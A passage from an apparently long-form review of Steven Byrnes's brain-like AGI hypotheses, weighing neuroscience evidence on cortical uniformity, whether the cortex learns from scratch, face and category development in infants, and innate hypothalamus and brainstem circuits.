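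Their companion paper lists ten candidate computations. The visual system could classify images rapidly by combining simple features into more complex ones. Working memory in the prefrontal cortex could depend on groups of neurons that stay active after a stimulus has gone. Language and motor areas might have circuits for putting events in order.

The most demanding item is variable binding, or attaching a value to a placeholder. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a listener has to attach "dog" to the role of chaser and "cat" to the role of chased, and easily swap them if the sentence changes. In one proposal, activity in one patch of prefrontal cortex works like an address that the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, use to select which other patch to read or update. In another, the brain represents words and roles as long lists of numbers and multiplies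 them together. A third relies on neurons firing in time with each other.

Marcus and colleagues call the list a preliminary guess, and nobody had established which of the proposed mechanisms, if any, the brain uses for variable binding. We also can't work out how many algorithms the cortex uses just from a list of what it does. A defender of uniformity can answer that one learning algorithm comes to classify images in one area and order words in another because the areas receive different inputs.

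In 2014 the authors also pointed out that artificial networks with a uniform design had made little progress in reasoning or in understanding language. That part of their case is weaker now that language models with a highly repetitive design do both. Uniform architecture therefore does not rule out abstract thought. This makes a uniform cortex more plausible, but it does not show that the cortex is uniform.

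The anatomical evidence they gathered from other researchers' work has held up better. About 75% of inhibitory neurons in the primary visual cortex belong to a class that includes fast-spiking cells. In the prefrontal cortex, a different class is the most common, at about 45%. Prefrontal excitatory neurons have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny bumps that receive most of their excitatory input, as those in the primary visual cortex. In sensory areas, prominent connections run upwards from layer 4, as in the canonical microcircuit, whereas motor cortex has little or no distinct layer 4 and its strongest local connections run down from layer 2 to layer 5.

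### New measurements of cortical neurons

Three studies from 2026 add much better data on how neurons differ between areas.

*Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization* (Feyerabend, Pommer and colleagues, 2026) compared two brain areas in marmosets, which are small monkeys. The areas are at opposite ends of the visual system: the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and the lateral prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and attention. The researchers recorded from single neurons in slices of living tissue and kept 483 recordings from 51 animals. A program trained on mouse neurons sorted the cells into excitatory, fast-spiking inhibitory and other inhibitory neurons. The comparison between areas used the 450 cells from the top three layers.

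| Median value | Excitatory, visual | Excitatory, prefrontal | Fast-spiking, visual | Fast-spiking, prefrontal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest current that makes the cell fire (picoamperes) | 25 | 85 | 175 | 77.5 |
| Input resistance (megaohms) | 464 | 205 | 184 | 244 |
| Width of the electrical spike (milliseconds) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Burst index (tendency to fire in quick bursts) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

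Prefrontal excitatory neurons need more than three times as much current to fire as visual ones, but prefrontal fast-spiking neurons need less than visual ones. Of 13 electrical properties, eight differed significantly between the two areas in excitatory neurons, eight in fast-spiking neurons and five in the others. The effect size for each property is a rank correlation that is 0 when the two groups overlap completely and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Added up across the properties, the effect sizes total 3.08 for excitatory neurons, 3.51 for fast-spiking neurons and 1.11 for the rest. The figures for fast-spiking neurons are less reliable because they come from fewer than 40 cells.

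The neurons also differed in shape. In the 31 excitatory neurons the team reconstructed, the upper dendrites (the branches that receive input) had a median total length of 2,979 micrometers in prefrontal cortex and 1,159 in visual cortex.

In *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality*, Palmer, Song and colleagues (2026) measured gene activity, and which stretches of DNA were accessible, in over three million cell nuclei from nine regions of the human cortex in six donors. They kept about 1.7 million nuclei after quality checks, and these fell into 24 broad subclasses. The proportions of cells varied across regions, but the genes that mark each subclass were similar, which is good evidence that the regions share the same broad cell types.

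Within a subclass, however, neurons used their genes differently in different regions. One statistical method found 4,101 such regional differences and a more sensitive one found 21,234, so the count depends heavily on the method. Excitatory neurons that connect cortical areas varied most, and supporting cells hardly varied. Many of the differences affected how neurons respond to signals. Along the axis from sensory regions to those that combine information from many sources, one version of a receptor component replaced another. The paper does not establish whether these differences come from the inputs each region receives or from early development. Between 5% and 15% of the region-specific genes showed the same regional pattern in the developing brain, so development probably accounts for at least some of the differences.

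Causes are easier to study in mice. *Lhx2 Regulates Distinct Dendritic Architecture of Pyramidal Neurons across Primary Sensory Areas* (Srivastava, Djama and colleagues, 2026) compared excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the areas for touch and vision. In adults, the upper dendrites averaged 1,752 micrometers in touch cortex (11 neurons) and 1,215 in visual cortex (13 neurons). The visual neurons also fired more readily. Both differences were already present at one month of age.

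The team suspected a gene called *Lhx2*, which affects how dendrites grow. Before birth, the cells that give rise to these neurons contained about 15% less *Lhx2* protein in the future visual cortex than in the future touch cortex. Deleting the gene from those cells in touch cortex made the resulting neurons' upper dendrites 45% shorter, about the same length as in normal visual cortex. Deleting it in visual cortex had almost no effect, and adding extra *Lhx2* there made the dendrites branch slightly more. The groups were small, with three or four mice each in the deletion experiments. Still, the result is evidence against the view that inputs alone make areas different, because part of the difference depends on a gene that is already active before the animal has seen anything.

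### Are these only different settings?

Byrnes responds to evidence of this kind by arguing that cortical areas differ in their hyperparameters. In machine learning, a hyperparameter is a setting that programmers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the number of neurons in a layer. Two networks with different hyperparameters can still use the same learning algorithm.

Some of the new results fit this reply well. *Lhx2* seems to act as a graded control on dendrite size, since more of it gives larger dendrites and less gives smaller ones. In the marmosets, excitatory neurons of similar size had similar input resistance in both areas, so size may explain much of the difference in how easily they fire. Brain scans also suggest gradual change. *Multimodal gradients unify local and global cortical organization* (Wang, Eichert and colleagues, 2025) compared the tissue, connections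 and activity of 228 cortical areas in ten adults. A single axis, with sensory and motor areas at one end, accounted for 29.6% of the variation in the combined measurements. That is a large share for one axis, but other factors account for the remaining 70% or so.

A small change of setting can also produce what looks like a new ability. Suppose that a group of neurons feeds part of its activity back to itself at every step:

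activity at the next step = w × activity now

If w is 0.5, about 3% of the activity is left after five steps, but if w is 1, the activity persists and the group has become a simple working memory. Neurons in the frontal cortex connect back to one another more often than those in primary sensory cortex, and Marcus's colleague Xiao-Jing Wang has built models in which such modest numerical changes give areas different abilities. So at least one of the ten computations might need no new algorithm.

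Other results are harder to explain as different settings of one algorithm. No single setting for excitability could make prefrontal excitatory neurons harder to trigger and prefrontal fast-spiking neurons easier to trigger. In the human atlas, the genes that changed along an axis usually did so in only one subclass of neuron. There must therefore be many settings, and the genome must control some of them separately for each type of cell. The missing layer 4 in motor cortex is also hard to call a setting, because the canonical microcircuit begins in layer 4.

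The larger problem with the reply is that no discovery about the cortex could prove Byrnes wrong unless he limits what counts as a setting. A programmer can always combine two unrelated programs, add a switch that selects between them, and call the switch a "setting" and the result "one algorithm".

He does offer a limit. His criterion for uniformity is that understanding one area should take researchers most of the way to understanding any other. This turns a question of definition into one about effort. Let A be the work needed to understand the first area, and let d be the extra work for each further area. Understanding N areas then takes:

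total work = A + (N − 1) × d

With 228 areas, the total is about 3.3 times A if each new area adds 1% of A, and more than 114 times A if each adds 50%. Both cases might casually be called "most of the way", but only the first fits the idea of a small team finding a simple core algorithm, so the criterion needs a number. These totals are upper limits, because an AGI might not need a counterpart of every area and a pattern in the settings could save effort.

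The hypothesis would be testable in principle if it had a number attached. Researchers could build a model of visual cortex that includes its learning rule, adjust a short list of settings they had agreed on in advance, and see how well the model predicts learning in prefrontal cortex. If it did far worse than a model built for prefrontal cortex from the start, that would count against uniformity in Byrnes's sense. So would finding an area that changes its synapses in response to a kind of signal that has no such effect in other areas, or finding that no organized response develops when visual input reaches the prefrontal cortex of a newborn ferret.

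Nobody can run the modeling test yet, because nobody understands even one area well enough. The 2026 studies don't substitute for it because they measured gene activity, shape and electrical behavior, but not how synapses change with learning or which neurons connect to which. Marcus predicted in 2014 that the important differences would appear only in those connections.

The evidence supports a common plan across the cortex with extensive local adjustment, some of it genetic. It rules out a cortex whose parts are identical except for their inputs. Outside the primary sensory areas, it is still unknown whether a single learning rule operates within that plan, and even in those areas the support comes mainly from one line of experiments. The claim that the whole cortex runs one simple algorithm goes well beyond this evidence.

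### The survey

For *Survey on cortical uniformity*, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos wrote to 135 experts who had been invited speakers at one of two neuroscience conferences, held in 2019 and 2021, and received six replies.

Each question asked the experts which of two opposed statements was closer to their view. On the first, one expert preferred the statement that a few simple structures repeat across the cortex, and three preferred the one that each area has its own building blocks. On the second, one thought that the genome directly encodes how each area processes information, and four thought that it specifies only each area's location, size and connections. At least one expert declined to choose on these two questions and left a comment instead.

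The third question is close to Byrnes's criterion. All six rejected the statement that understanding one area would give an almost complete picture of the rest. They preferred the opposite, that nobody will understand the neocortex even roughly without studying every area in depth.

The six respondents were not a random sample. Only 4% of those asked replied, and people with strong opinions about cortical differences may have been the most likely to do so. A commenter calculated that, if the sample had been random, there would be about a 99% chance that most neuroscientists agree with the six. Sevilla and Villalobos do not consider the replies representative, and warn that the wording is confusing. The options were also extreme. Someone who thinks that studying one area would teach us 70% of what we need to know about the next would agree with Byrnes but have no good answer to the third question.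 Another commenter suspected that specialists who spend their careers on the details of one region will give those details more weight than an engineer would.

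## Does the cortex start life untrained?

Byrnes's division of the brain can hold without a uniform cortex, but not if the cortex already works well at birth. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he claims that until the cortex, striatum or cerebellum has learned something, its signals help the animal no more often than chance. He compares these parts to a memory store, which is very useful once filled but holds almost nothing at birth.

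### What the claim allows

Besides learning rules and large-scale wiring, the genome can still set how a cortical area turns input into output and the age at which it learns fastest. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used to recognize images, are similar. They are built to detect small patterns anywhere in a picture, so they learn some kinds of pattern much more easily than others, but they can't tell objects apart until they are trained.

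Innate behavior is compatible with the claim too. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for singing one. A learning circuit could try out sounds, keep the ones the brainstem rewarded, and arrive at the species' normal song. Most people would call that song innate, even though the circuit that produces it started out useless.

Learning from scratch is also narrower than plasticity, the brain's general capacity to change. For example, the superior colliculus aligns its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements, and can correct an animal's aim when prism glasses shift the view. Byrnes guesses that this correction might involve about eight adjustable numbers, and the circuit is useful before any of them changes. A system that learns from scratch may adjust millions of numbers, and would probably work better with more.

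To refute the claim, researchers would have to find something useful that a young animal does, show that the animal did not learn it, and show that the cortex, striatum or cerebellum is responsible. Byrnes expects a few minor exceptions, so one small cluster of cells would not be enough.

Many findings about young brains do not meet this standard. Some may show learning before birth, since a fetus already hears sounds and feels its own movements, and the claim allows for such learning. Others show innate layout, in which the genome determines where an area is and what it connects to but does not give it anything useful to do.

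### Newborn behavior

If Byrnes is right, anything useful that newborns do without learning it must come from outside the cortex, mainly from the brainstem and hypothalamus. He cites two papers in support. Morton and Johnson wrote in 1991 that the evidence increasingly suggested that structures beneath the cortex control newborns' perception and movement. In 2023 Blumberg and Adolph argued that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They think infancy researchers have often credited the cortex with movements that the brainstem controls.

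Such research is also hard to interpret for other reasons. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, partly because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Two respected books nevertheless report the copying as fact. Abilities seen in older infants could plausibly be learned, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds.

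If Blumberg and Adolph are right about movement, Byrnes's prediction holds there. But their argument is less informative about what the cortex contains. A newborn's visual cortex might distinguish animals from furniture without influencing the baby's muscles, and that knowledge would matter for the argument about unlabeled concepts.

Byrnes also argues from uniformity. If the cortex runs one algorithm everywhere, he can't see how it could do such varied work without learning. This argument is only as strong as the evidence for uniformity, and there is little outside the primary sensory areas.

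He is confident in the hypothesis mainly because he has spent years assuming it is true while trying to explain facts about neuroscience and psychology, and he keeps finding explanations that strike him as elegant. The assumption restricts him but still leaves him a good deal of freedom, because he can assign any clearly innate behavior to the brainstem. His explanations should count for more when someone else has independently shown which part of the brain is responsible.

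Few neuroscientists have taken a public position. Randall O'Reilly, who builds computational models of the brain, thinks the cortex learns from scratch, but Byrnes thinks most neuroscientists have never asked the question in these terms. One veteran told Byrnes that it sounded too much like "nature versus nurture", a debate everyone had tired of in the 1990s.

### Random wiring

One of Byrnes's arguments is that pattern separation would prevent evolution from giving some circuits a head start, even if a head start would help. In pattern separation, the brain mixes a few signals into a much larger number of combinations before learning from them.

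Suppose Ana's noodle bar is crowded on wet weekdays and dry weekends, and quiet otherwise. A neuron that simply adds up its inputs cannot learn this. If rain and weekends each push its prediction up, a wet weekend pushes it up twice, although the place is then quiet. The problem disappears if another cell fires only when both conditions hold. With every signal equal to 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off:

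crowding = rain + weekend − 2 × (rain and weekend together)

The result is 1 on wet weekdays and dry weekends, and 0 on other days. An animal can't know in advance which combinations will prove useful, so the brain seems to produce a huge number of them:

1. A bundle of signals reaches a large population of tiny neurons called granule cells.
2. Each granule cell receives a random handful of the signals and fires when enough of them arrive together.
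3. With so many cells, some happen to detect useful combinations.
4. An output neuron receives signals from many granule cells, and adjusts the strength of each connection according to its errors.

Only the last step involves learning. Artificial networks can adjust many layers at once by passing corrections backwards through them, but nobody has established that biological neurons can do the same. Random mixing gives the brain some of the benefit of an extra layer without having to pass corrections back through it.

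If the mixing is random, the cell that detects "rain and weekend" in one brain will detect something else in another. The genome therefore can't set the output neuron's connections to the right strengths in advance, so the neuron has to learn them from scratch.

The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Granule cells also occur in the hippocampus and in layer 4 of many areas of the neocortex. The best evidence for random wiring comes from fruit flies, because genetically identical flies have different wiring in the corresponding part of their brains. Byrnes is less sure that the wiring is random in vertebrates.

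A reader named Jan, commenting under Byrnes's post, accepted the argument from pattern separation for the cerebellum and the fruit fly but not for the cortex. Neighboring cells in layer 4 respond to similar things, so a neuron that picks its inputs at random from one neighborhood will get similar information in every animal, and evolution could build on that. Jan added that connections from layer 4 to the layers above are visibly non-random. Learning could have produced that structure, but animals that have never seen anything already have organized responses in their visual cortex. Pattern separation is therefore a fairly good argument that the cerebellum starts untrained, but a weak one for the neocortex, where most of the safety-relevant concepts would be.

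### What a genome can specify

Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think that the mind contains many specialized mechanisms, often called modules, that evolved to solve particular problems. Cosmides and Tooby's best-known example is a mechanism for detecting cheats. People find a certain logic puzzle much easier when it is about catching someone who has taken a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. But adults may have learned this skill through years of practice with bargains, and their performance on the puzzle doesn't show which part of the brain they use.

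Other researchers compare the cortex to a pretrained network. Developers often take a network trained on one task and adapt it to another with relatively little data. On this view, evolution provides the initial training, and learning during childhood completes it.

The size of the genome limits how literally we can take that comparison. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

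3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes

A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, by a common estimate. The genome would have only one bit for every 16,000 of them, even if it encoded nothing else. If it described only the granule cells of the cerebellum, it would still have just one bit for every eight cells. The genome therefore cannot specify a trained brain connection by connection, the way a developer can copy a trained network.

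*A critique of pure learning*, a 2019 paper by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that animals are born with much of what they need, and that evolution has had to fit it through a "genomic bottleneck". The genome can't list every connection, so on this view it must specify compact rules that generate useful circuits as the brain grows.

Wiring rules can take up very little of the genome. Suppose a detector for edges at one angle needs a 7-by-7 grid of connection strengths, with 4 bits for each, or 196 bits in total. Detectors for 16 angles would take 3,136 bits, or 392 bytes, which is about a two-millionth of the genome's capacity. One more rule could repeat them across the whole visual cortex. The real figure would be different because growing tissue doesn't read connection strengths from a list, but the genome clearly has room for simple content that the brain can reuse many times.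 It doesn't have room for a detailed description of the world, and nobody knows of a compact wiring rule for a concept like debt.

Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole and doesn't consider that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in how much they learn. Foals can walk within hours of birth, but that alone doesn't show that their cortex is doing anything useful. The genome's size can't settle this disagreement, because a compact rule could build a circuit in either region.

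### Edges before sight

Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, a property called orientation selectivity. Ferrets are convenient for studying how it develops because they don't open their eyes until about a month after birth. According to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence*, their neurons already prefer particular angles when their eyes open, even in ferrets kept in the dark since before light could affect them through their closed eyelids.

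Experience still adds a lot. *An early phase of instructive plasticity* describes selectivity as relatively small at eye opening and increasing substantially over the next week or two. Inhibitory neurons seem to become selective later. *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons* reports that these cells became selective only after the eyes opened. On an index where higher values mean stronger selectivity, they averaged 0.54 after four to seven days of vision and 0.52 after more than eight days, so they had apparently finished developing it quickly. A preference for the direction an edge moves is absent at eye opening and requires visual experience.

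Kittens can form orientation maps without vision, but they need vision to maintain them. *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain* describes normal maps in kittens that spent their first three weeks without vision, and degraded maps after longer deprivation.

Darkness does not deprive the cortex of all visual input, however. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. They could teach the cortex about edges in the following way:

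1. The front of a wave activates a line of neighboring retinal cells at nearly the same time.
2. A cortical neuron that receives signals from several of those cells fires.
3. Connections that were active together become stronger.
4. After many waves, the neuron responds best to a line at one angle.

Byrnes suggests that retinal waves may serve as fake training data. If so, a ferret raised in the dark learns its edge detectors before it sees anything. If the detectors would develop even without the waves, the genome specifies some of the cortex's content directly. Raising ferrets in the dark cannot show which explanation is right, because the waves continue.

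Either way, evolution has prepared the cortex for a feature of the world that the animal has not yet seen. Learning from the waves still counts as learning from scratch under Byrnes's definition. But evolution would have supplied both the training data and the learning algorithm, which is quite close to what other people mean by evolutionary pretraining. Jan noted that animals can more or less find their way around as soon as their eyes open. That would be strong evidence of useful innate content if their cortex were guiding them, but the superior colliculus also processes vision and might be enough to guide them.

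### Faces

Newborn babies prefer looking at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth over the same pattern upside down. The review *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) cites reports of a preference for faces within minutes of birth and even in the womb. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face have a similar preference, so at least some animals do not need to learn it.

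Newborns may not prefer faces as such. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* argues that faces merely combine several things newborns like, such as more features in the upper half. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that neither chicks nor babies show a general preference for top-heavy patterns. Which part of the brain the preference comes from matters more for Byrnes's claim.

Morton and Johnson proposed an innate mechanism, CONSPEC, that turns the baby's gaze towards faces, and a second mechanism, CONLERN, that starts out unspecialized and learns from the faces the baby sees. *Fast Detector/First Responder* places CONSPEC in subcortical structures and describes the cortex as specializing gradually. This closely fits Byrnes's two subsystems. It also explains why babies' interest in simple face-like patterns fades over the first few months, and why five-month-olds prefer moving faces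 with more detail.

Two experiments challenge this account by finding that regions above the brainstem respond to face-like patterns in very young animals. *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns* reports recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old. Each pattern appeared and disappeared 0.8 times a second, so that the brain's response would have the same rhythm. Upright face-like patterns produced a stronger response than inverted ones. The researchers traced the response to parts of the cortex that overlap with the adult circuit for faces, and concluded that the cortical route is already functional at birth.

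But scalp recordings can locate activity only roughly, and the cortex might only have been receiving signals from a detector lower in the brain. The babies also had between one and four days to look at faces before the test.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara avoided the second problem by recording from single neurons in young chicks that had never seen a face. The neurons were in the caudolateral nidopallium, a part of the forebrain that *Face processing in animal models* compares to the human prefrontal cortex. They responded much more to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted or lopsided one. This result is the best evidence for innate content in anything resembling the cortex.

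Even so, the chicks may not need those neurons to prefer faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara could decode the face-like pattern from the neurons' activity soon after the pattern appeared, and they suspect that an earlier, subcortical stage had already detected it. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* adds that damage to several parts of the chick forebrain impaired learning but never the tendency to turn towards other chickens. So the neurons carry innate information, but no experiment has shown that they produce the useful behavior.

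The strongest evidence for Byrnes's view comes from monkeys. Adult monkeys have face patches, clusters of hundreds of thousands of neurons that respond mainly to faces. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised infant monkeys without letting them see faces for about a year. Their caretakers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys in the room, although the infants could still hear and smell them. Brain scans then showed no face patches, but areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their normal places. The monkeys preferred to look at hands, and their responses to faces never became as strong as those of other monkeys, even after they were allowed to see them.

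Monkeys raised normally also take time to develop face patches. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four infants, two of them scanned extensively from the age of 10 days. Still pictures of faces did not produce a selective response until about 200 days.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara doubt that this rules out an innate face detector. Brain scans could miss scattered face-selective neurons, and other researchers have recorded some in monkeys less than six weeks old. A year without seeing faces might also have damaged a system that was present at birth. Normal monkeys were interested in faces before they had face patches, so something else was directing their attention. These are good reasons to believe in a detector outside the face patches, but they give us little reason to think that the patches themselves come with innate knowledge of faces.

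### Maps at birth

Face patches end up in nearly the same places in different monkeys, which is surprising if monkeys learn to recognize faces. In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) explain this by innate maps, in which neighboring points on the retina connect, through several stages, to neighboring points in the visual cortex. In newborn macaques, these maps already extend into areas that will later respond to faces. Genes establish the initial maps, and retinal waves refine them.

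Monkeys usually look straight at a face, so its image falls on the center of the retina. Neurons that handle the center each respond to a small region, which makes them respond most strongly to short, curved lines. Faces contain many such lines, and with experience some of the neurons come to respond more strongly to faces than to other round things such as clocks. Scenes extend into the edges of vision, where neurons respond most strongly to longer, straighter lines, so areas for scenes form elsewhere.

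The same process produces areas for things too recent to have influenced the evolution of the cortex. Monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed areas for those symbols in consistent places. People who can read have an area for text, and children who played a lot of Pokémon developed one for its characters.

Human newborns have some of the same layout. Kamps, Hendrix and colleagues (2020), in *Connectivity at the origins of domain specificity*, scanned 30 sleeping babies with an average age of 27 days. In 27 of them, activity was more strongly correlated within the future face areas and within the future scene areas than between the two sets of areas. The future face areas also had stronger links to the part of the primary visual cortex that handles the center of vision. Babies of this age do not yet have adult-like responses to faces or scenes, so these connections exist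 before the areas take on their adult function.

Labonte, Moser and colleagues (2025) studied the whole cortex in *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth*. They scanned eight sleeping newborns over two to five days and had enough data from six of them for the main analysis. Patterns of linked activity had a correlation of 0.78 between scans of the same infant on different days, and 0.62 between different infants. The researchers also mapped each infant's cortical areas from half of the scans and tested the map on the other half. It fitted better than randomly rotated versions of the same map by 4.4 standard deviations on average. Each infant apparently had an individual arrangement of cortical areas soon after birth.

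Some organization appears even in tissue without a body. In 2025, Tal Sharf and colleagues reported that neurons fire in repeated sequences in human brain organoids, which are small clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells. The organoids had never received sensory input. Nobody has shown that the sequences represent anything or would help an animal.

All these results are evidence of innate layout, which Byrnes accepts, but they weaken the contrast between layout and content. Kobylkov and Vallortigara ask why the central part of the map should suit faces so well unless evolution had adapted it to them. Evolution might have arranged the cortex so that almost any young primate would learn about faces, without building in a face detector.

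### Categories at two months

Babies learn quickly, so researchers would ideally measure what their visual cortex represents in the first hours of life. The best large study so far tested them at two months. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake babies and got usable scans from 101. The babies saw 36 pictures, three for each of 12 categories such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The study left out faces, for which people might have special mechanisms.

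For every pair of pictures, the researchers measured how similar the resulting patterns of brain activity were. They then tested whether, for example, two animals produced more similar patterns than an animal and a tree. The first two rows of the table give results for the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, adjusted for the size, elongation, color and compactness of the pictured objects. All the figures are correlations.

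| Comparison | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping by animate or inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grouping of inanimate things by real-world size | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Similarity to the adult pattern, ventral area | 0.58 | 0.65 | (reference) |
| Similarity to the adult pattern, lateral area | 0.12 | 0.30 | (reference) |

The distinction between animate and inanimate things was weak at two months but already present. Rubber ducks grouped with the animals at every age. The lateral area, on the side of the brain, responds to objects in adults. It comes before the ventral area in the usual account of visual processing but matured after it, so the visual cortex does not simply develop from its first stage to its last.

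The team also compared the babies' brains with two versions of an artificial image-recognition network, one with random connection strengths and one trained on a large collection of pictures. The trained network matched the babies' visual cortex better. So by two months, something has organized this part of the cortex much as training organizes an artificial network.

The study can't show what produced the categories. Byrnes estimates that the babies had had more than 2 million waking seconds to learn from. O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that experience explains everything, because two-month-olds have blurred vision and poor color vision. They suggest that an innate responsiveness to categories works together with learning. A similar study in the first days of life would be more informative. If the categories were already there, the most likely explanations would be innate content and learning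 in the womb from retinal waves. Byrnes's account would be more plausible if they appeared over several weeks.

Useful behavior appears later than these responses. Infants' looking behavior shows no distinction between animals and large or small objects until about 10 months. Strictly refuting Byrnes requires showing that the categories make some difference to a newborn's life, which would be hard even if babies were born with them.

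For programmers who want to find a concept in an AGI's world-model, it matters more that the analysis compared patterns of activity between babies. Similar categories must therefore occupy roughly similar places in different brains, which is a little better than having no labels at all. But each measurement covered a cube of tissue three millimeters across, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Measurements that coarse can show roughly where the brain handles animals, but not which neurons represent a particular animal, let alone human welfare.

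### When does a growing brain start to learn?

Jan's main objection to Byrnes was that "randomly initialized" may be meaningless for a brain. A programmer gives an artificial network random connection strengths and then starts training it, but a brain has no such starting point. Jan asked whether training would start when the neural tube forms, when the first synapses appear, after the brain prunes its surplus synapses, at birth, or even later. Growth and learning overlap throughout this period, so Jan thought the line between initialization and refinement was a matter of taste. Retinal waves, for example, train the cortex while it is still growing.

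Jan also asked why animals would not have evolved such an easy advantage as inborn edge detectors. Edges have been around for as long as eyes, and an animal born able to detect them would have less to learn.

Byrnes replied with a test that doesn't need a starting moment. He asked whether someone could eventually write a program that learns from scratch and does the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons. Jan agreed that this was possible, and thought that evolution's shortcuts might save some time but weren't strictly necessary. Later in the exchange Jan was less sure, because children have a lot to learn in little time and any head start might be essential.

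This reply shifts the discussion from babies to software. It concedes much of the original claim, since a program could learn from scratch even if no animal did. But it is nearly all Byrnes needs for his argument about unlabeled concepts, whatever a newborn's cortex contains.

The reply gives much less support to his prediction that brain-like AGI would be cheap to train, which depends on how much learning evolution's shortcuts save a child. Innate edge detectors probably save little, because artificial networks learn them easily. A head start on animals, objects or other people might save far more, but researchers have not yet scanned babies early enough to know whether the cortex has one.

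## Do the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the brain's goals?

If a newborn's cortex can do little or nothing useful, another part of the brain has to keep the animal alive and give it reasons to learn. Byrnes assigns both jobs to the Steering Subsystem. His hypothesis combines three claims:

- The genome builds circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that work without learning.
- Nothing in these regions learns from scratch, though experience can adjust their circuits in small ways.
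- Everything that an animal or a person wants traces back to these circuits.

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim in its basic form, since a newborn that had to learn to breathe would die. The safety arguments depend mostly on the last claim. Byrnes relies on it when he expects an AGI without human drives to be indifferent to people, and when he plans to copy the circuits behind human kindness. Copying those circuits would be harder if they had learned a great deal during a person's life, because researchers would also have to reproduce the learning.

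In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares innate circuits to "business logic", a programmer's term for code written for specific practical requirements, such as attaching the right forms to a Californian tax return. The genome's equivalents would be rules like "when cold, get goosebumps". One rule can have many effects. When an animal is underfed, for example, its brain makes it feel hungry, makes food more rewarding, slows growth, lowers fertility and dulls pain.

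### A second set of senses

Rules like these are useless without information about the world. To a mouse, a diving hawk is a dark shape that expands in the upper part of its view, and researchers can imitate one with a growing dark disc on a screen above the cage. In Byrnes's account, the mouse escapes like this:

1. The eye sends signals to the superior colliculus as well as to the visual cortex.
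2. Circuits in the superior colliculus detect that something overhead is dark and expanding.
3. Those circuits activate others in the brainstem that make the mouse run.

The mouse doesn't need a concept of a hawk or experience of an earlier attack to flee. The visual cortex could learn to recognize hawks much more accurately, but the genome can't wire an escape circuit to neurons whose roles are not yet settled.

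Byrnes finds the same duplication in other senses. Taste signals go to an area of the cortex and also to a cluster of neurons in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Smell also seems to have a little-known direct route to the Steering Subsystem. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited such duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes disagrees and would build both systems into an AGI, because a fixed detector suits dangers that stay the same for thousands of generations, but only a learning system can learn to recognize the smell of one particular tree.

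Fruit flies similarly send smell signals both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. This makes it more plausible that the division is old and useful. But an escape circuit can work without producing a reward signal, so a second set of senses supports the claim about innate circuits much more than the claim about motivation.

### Counting cell types

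In *Asterisk*, Marblestone uses an atlas of the mouse brain to support the two-subsystem picture. He argues that a learning system needs only a generic scaffold and a learning algorithm, while a system that teaches it must contain a lot of specific information about the life of the species. He therefore expects more specialized biology in the Steering Subsystem.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) published the atlas in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*. They measured gene activity in 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the mouse brain and sorted the cells into 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. The midbrain had the most variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which together with the midbrain make up the brainstem.

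A second atlas gives similar results. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them neuronal. Three groups centered on the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain 3,875 of the neuronal clusters, or 74%. Those regions' true share is somewhat lower, because the groups also include some cells from the amygdala, thalamus and cerebellum. All the excitatory neurons of the cortex, including the hippocampus, fall into only 517 clusters, although the cortex is 4 to 15 times larger than the other major structures.

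Even small neighborhoods in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain varied neurons, so the brainstem's many small parts may not fully explain why it has more types. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, counted the broader kinds of neuron among each cell's 50 nearest neighbors. The count was substantially higher in these three regions.

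Having many cell types gives the genome many addresses to use in its wiring rules. Suppose it had one yes-or-no rule for each ordered pair of the 1,404 types in the group centered on the hypothalamus, specifying whether the first type connects to the second:

1,404 × 1,404 ≈ 2 million bits, or about 250 kilobytes

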